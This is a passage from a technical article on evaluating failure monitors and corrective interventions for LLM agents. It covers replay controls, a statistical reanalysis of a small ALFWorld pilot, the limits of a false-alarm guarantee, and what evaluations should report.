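| Interrupt at random, as often as the monitor does | Any interruption would have worked, whatever its timing. |
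| Push the activations equally hard in a random direction | Any disturbance of that size would have changed the answer. |
| Count the successes that the intervention breaks | The gain on failing runs came at the expense of sound ones. |

*MASIF* shows how much the first control can matter. The researchers took 50 successful and 50 failed runs from each of seven multi-agent systems, restored the state at a local mistake, and continued with either the original step or a corrected one. Four of the seven results follow.

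| System and benchmark | Failures rescued by replay alone | Failures rescued by repair | Successes kept by replay alone | Successes kept by repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% | 98.0% | 91.7% |
| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% | 82.0% | 78.0% |
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% | 89.3% | 90.5% |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | 36.7% | 40.4% |

On GSMPlus, a set of maths problems, half the failed runs succeeded with the repair, and almost as many succeeded on replay alone. The difference of 7.3 points could be due to chance (95% interval −3.0 to 17.7). Without the replay control, the repair would appear to have rescued all of those runs. On GAIA, 60% of successful runs failed with the repair, and even more failed on replay alone. Changes in web pages may have contributed, since GAIA tasks often involve the web.

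Even with a replay of the original step as a control, part of the gain may come from Gemini 3.1 Pro's knowledge, because that model wrote the corrections. Another control, like Dubey's resampling test, would have the agent's own model rewrite the step with no hint about the error.

The count of broken successes should cover every kind of run that the monitor could flag, including those without the failure under study.

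### How much can a 50-task pilot show?

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks and turning the intervention on only if the failure rate exceeds the threshold by a safety margin. In their 50-task ALFWorld pilot, r was about 12% and d about 56%.

The underlying counts are not reported, but the percentages fit three runs of each task. In that case, the agent would have succeeded alone in 16 of 150 runs. The intervention would have turned 9 of those successes into failures and rescued 16 of the 134 failures. The net gain of 7 runs in 150 matches the reported 4.7 percentage points. The disruption rate is therefore probably based on 16 runs.

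For a rate q̂ measured on n runs, Wilson's formula gives the 95% interval

(q̂ + z²/2n ± z√(q̂(1 − q̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The threshold p* needs a different calculation because it depends on two uncertain rates, with p*/(1 − p*) = d/r. The standard error of the logarithm of d/r is about

√((1 − d)/9 + (1 − r)/16) = 0.32

so d/r is about 4.7, with an interval from 2.5 to 8.9. Converting these back gives the last row.

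| Quantity | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption rate d | 9 of 16 | 0.56 | 0.33 to 0.77 |
| Recovery rate r | 16 of 134 | 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.19 |
| Failure rate p | 134 of 150 | 0.89 | 0.83 to 0.93 |
| Threshold d/(r + d) | | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.90 |

The failure rate of 0.89 lies inside the threshold's interval, so we can't tell from the pilot whether the intervention helps. The change in success calculated directly from the pairs is also inconclusive, with an interval from −1.8 to +11.2 points. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat three runs of the same task as independent.

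If each pair comes from a different task, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true change Δ is roughly

N = 7.85 · s/Δ²

where s is the share of pairs in which the outcome changes. In the pilot, s was 25/150, or 0.17. The table uses that value except in the last row, where Vasudev and colleagues' results imply about 0.34.

| True change in success | Tasks needed, each run both ways |
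|---|---|
| +4.7 points, as in the pilot | 600 |
| +2.8 points, the largest gain in the full ALFWorld test | 1,700 |
| +1.1 points, calibrated ROLLBACK in the full test | 10,800 |
| −26 points, MiniMax with ROLLBACK on HotPotQA | 40 |

A 50-task pilot can therefore detect a large drop in performance like MiniMax's, but it can't confirm a small gain. Determining whether the effect estimated in the ALFWorld pilot is positive or negative would take about 600 tasks. A developer who would ignore a gain below five points doesn't need the larger samples.

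The pilot's estimate was also too high. At the full test's failure rate of 94%, the pilot's r and d predict a gain of about 8 points, but ROLLBACK gained only one or two. One possible reason is that ROLLBACK had the largest gain of the variants in the pilot, and the largest of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

When successes are rare, a developer can measure d more efficiently by collecting extra runs without the intervention and branching from equal numbers of successes and failures, as in *MASIF*. With 50 successes, an estimate of 0.56 would have an interval of 0.42 to 0.69. The developer still needs to run replays without a repair, because some of those successes were lucky.

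### What a false-alarm guarantee covers

A developer can also limit the damage by proving that the monitor will rarely interrupt a sound run. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, do this for a monitor that learns simple rules, such as "this tool call failed and repeats an earlier action". At each step, X_t is 1 if any rule matches and 0 otherwise. The monitor starts with evidence E₀ = 1 and updates it by

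E_t = E_{t−1} · exp(λX_t) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(λ))

where p₀ is a reference rate of matches and λ sets the weight of each match. The harness intervenes when the evidence reaches 1/α. In their experiment, p₀ was 0.78, λ was 0.328 and α was 0.01. A match multiplies the evidence by about 1.07, a step without one multiplies it by 0.77, and the evidence has to reach 100. Even if a rule matches at every step, that takes 73 steps.

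The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − β over the training data:

Pr(intervene | no intervention needed) ≤ δ₀ + e₀

The term δ₀ accounts for a new run having an unusually high match rate compared with the training runs, and e₀ accounts for evidence crossing the threshold by chance. A similar bound limits the probability of missing a run that needs intervention. Lowering α reduces false alarms but weakens the detection guarantee, which becomes meaningless as α approaches zero. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, δ₀ is 0.02, and the bound on false interventions is 3% with α = 0.01 and 7% with α = 0.05.

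The guarantee needs two main assumptions. First, a new run that needs intervention must be exchangeable with the recorded runs that needed it, meaning that their order carries no information, and the same must hold among runs that don't need intervention. A new model version or a new kind of request can violate this. Second, the learned monitor must be stable, meaning that swapping some training runs for others rarely changes its match rates much. A proof checker verified the mathematics, but it can't verify that a particular agent meets these assumptions.

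With little data, the bound can be loose. The reported settings imply that only 34 of the 180 training runs were successes. Even with perfect stability, a simplified form of the bound with β = 0.1 gives

δ₀ ≤ 0.1 + √((1 + ln 20)/68) = 0.34

before adding e₀. On 120 test tasks, the monitor actually stopped 3 of 22 successful runs (14%) and 29 of 98 failing ones (30%). With so few successes, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is 5% to 33%.

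Stopping these runs saved 34% of the tokens. The share of correct results among finished runs rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, but the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19, because stopping a run can't make it succeed.

The theorem also doesn't bound the benefit of a more useful intervention. A run is labeled as needing intervention based on its outcome without one, and in this experiment the label means that the run failed. Flagging a failure that no available action can repair therefore still counts as a correct detection. For the shop, the guarantee would limit how many sound refunds the harness interrupts, and therefore how many it can break, but it would set no minimum for how many wrong refunds the intervention corrects.

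### What to report for each type of failure

An evaluation should assign failure types before anyone sees the repair results. Jin and colleagues did this, and left one maths benchmark out of their failure-type analysis because an independent judge could not reproduce its labels. The evaluation should also use the harness that will run in practice. In their tests, an 18-word instruction raised Qwen's SQuAD score by 66.2 points in a minimal harness but by only 2.2 points in one that returned error messages.

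For each type of failure, the report should give:

- the point in the run where the intervention starts, the signal available there and its within-task AUROC
- the intervention, model and harness, with the time and money allowed
- the number of different tasks, the runs per task, and how many runs failed and succeeded without the intervention
- the failures rescued and successes broken, beside the same counts for a replay without a repair
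- the change in success, with an interval that accounts for repeated runs of the same task, and the smallest change the test could have detected
- the number of failures that the intervention contained without completing the task
- which outcomes come from executed runs and which are estimates
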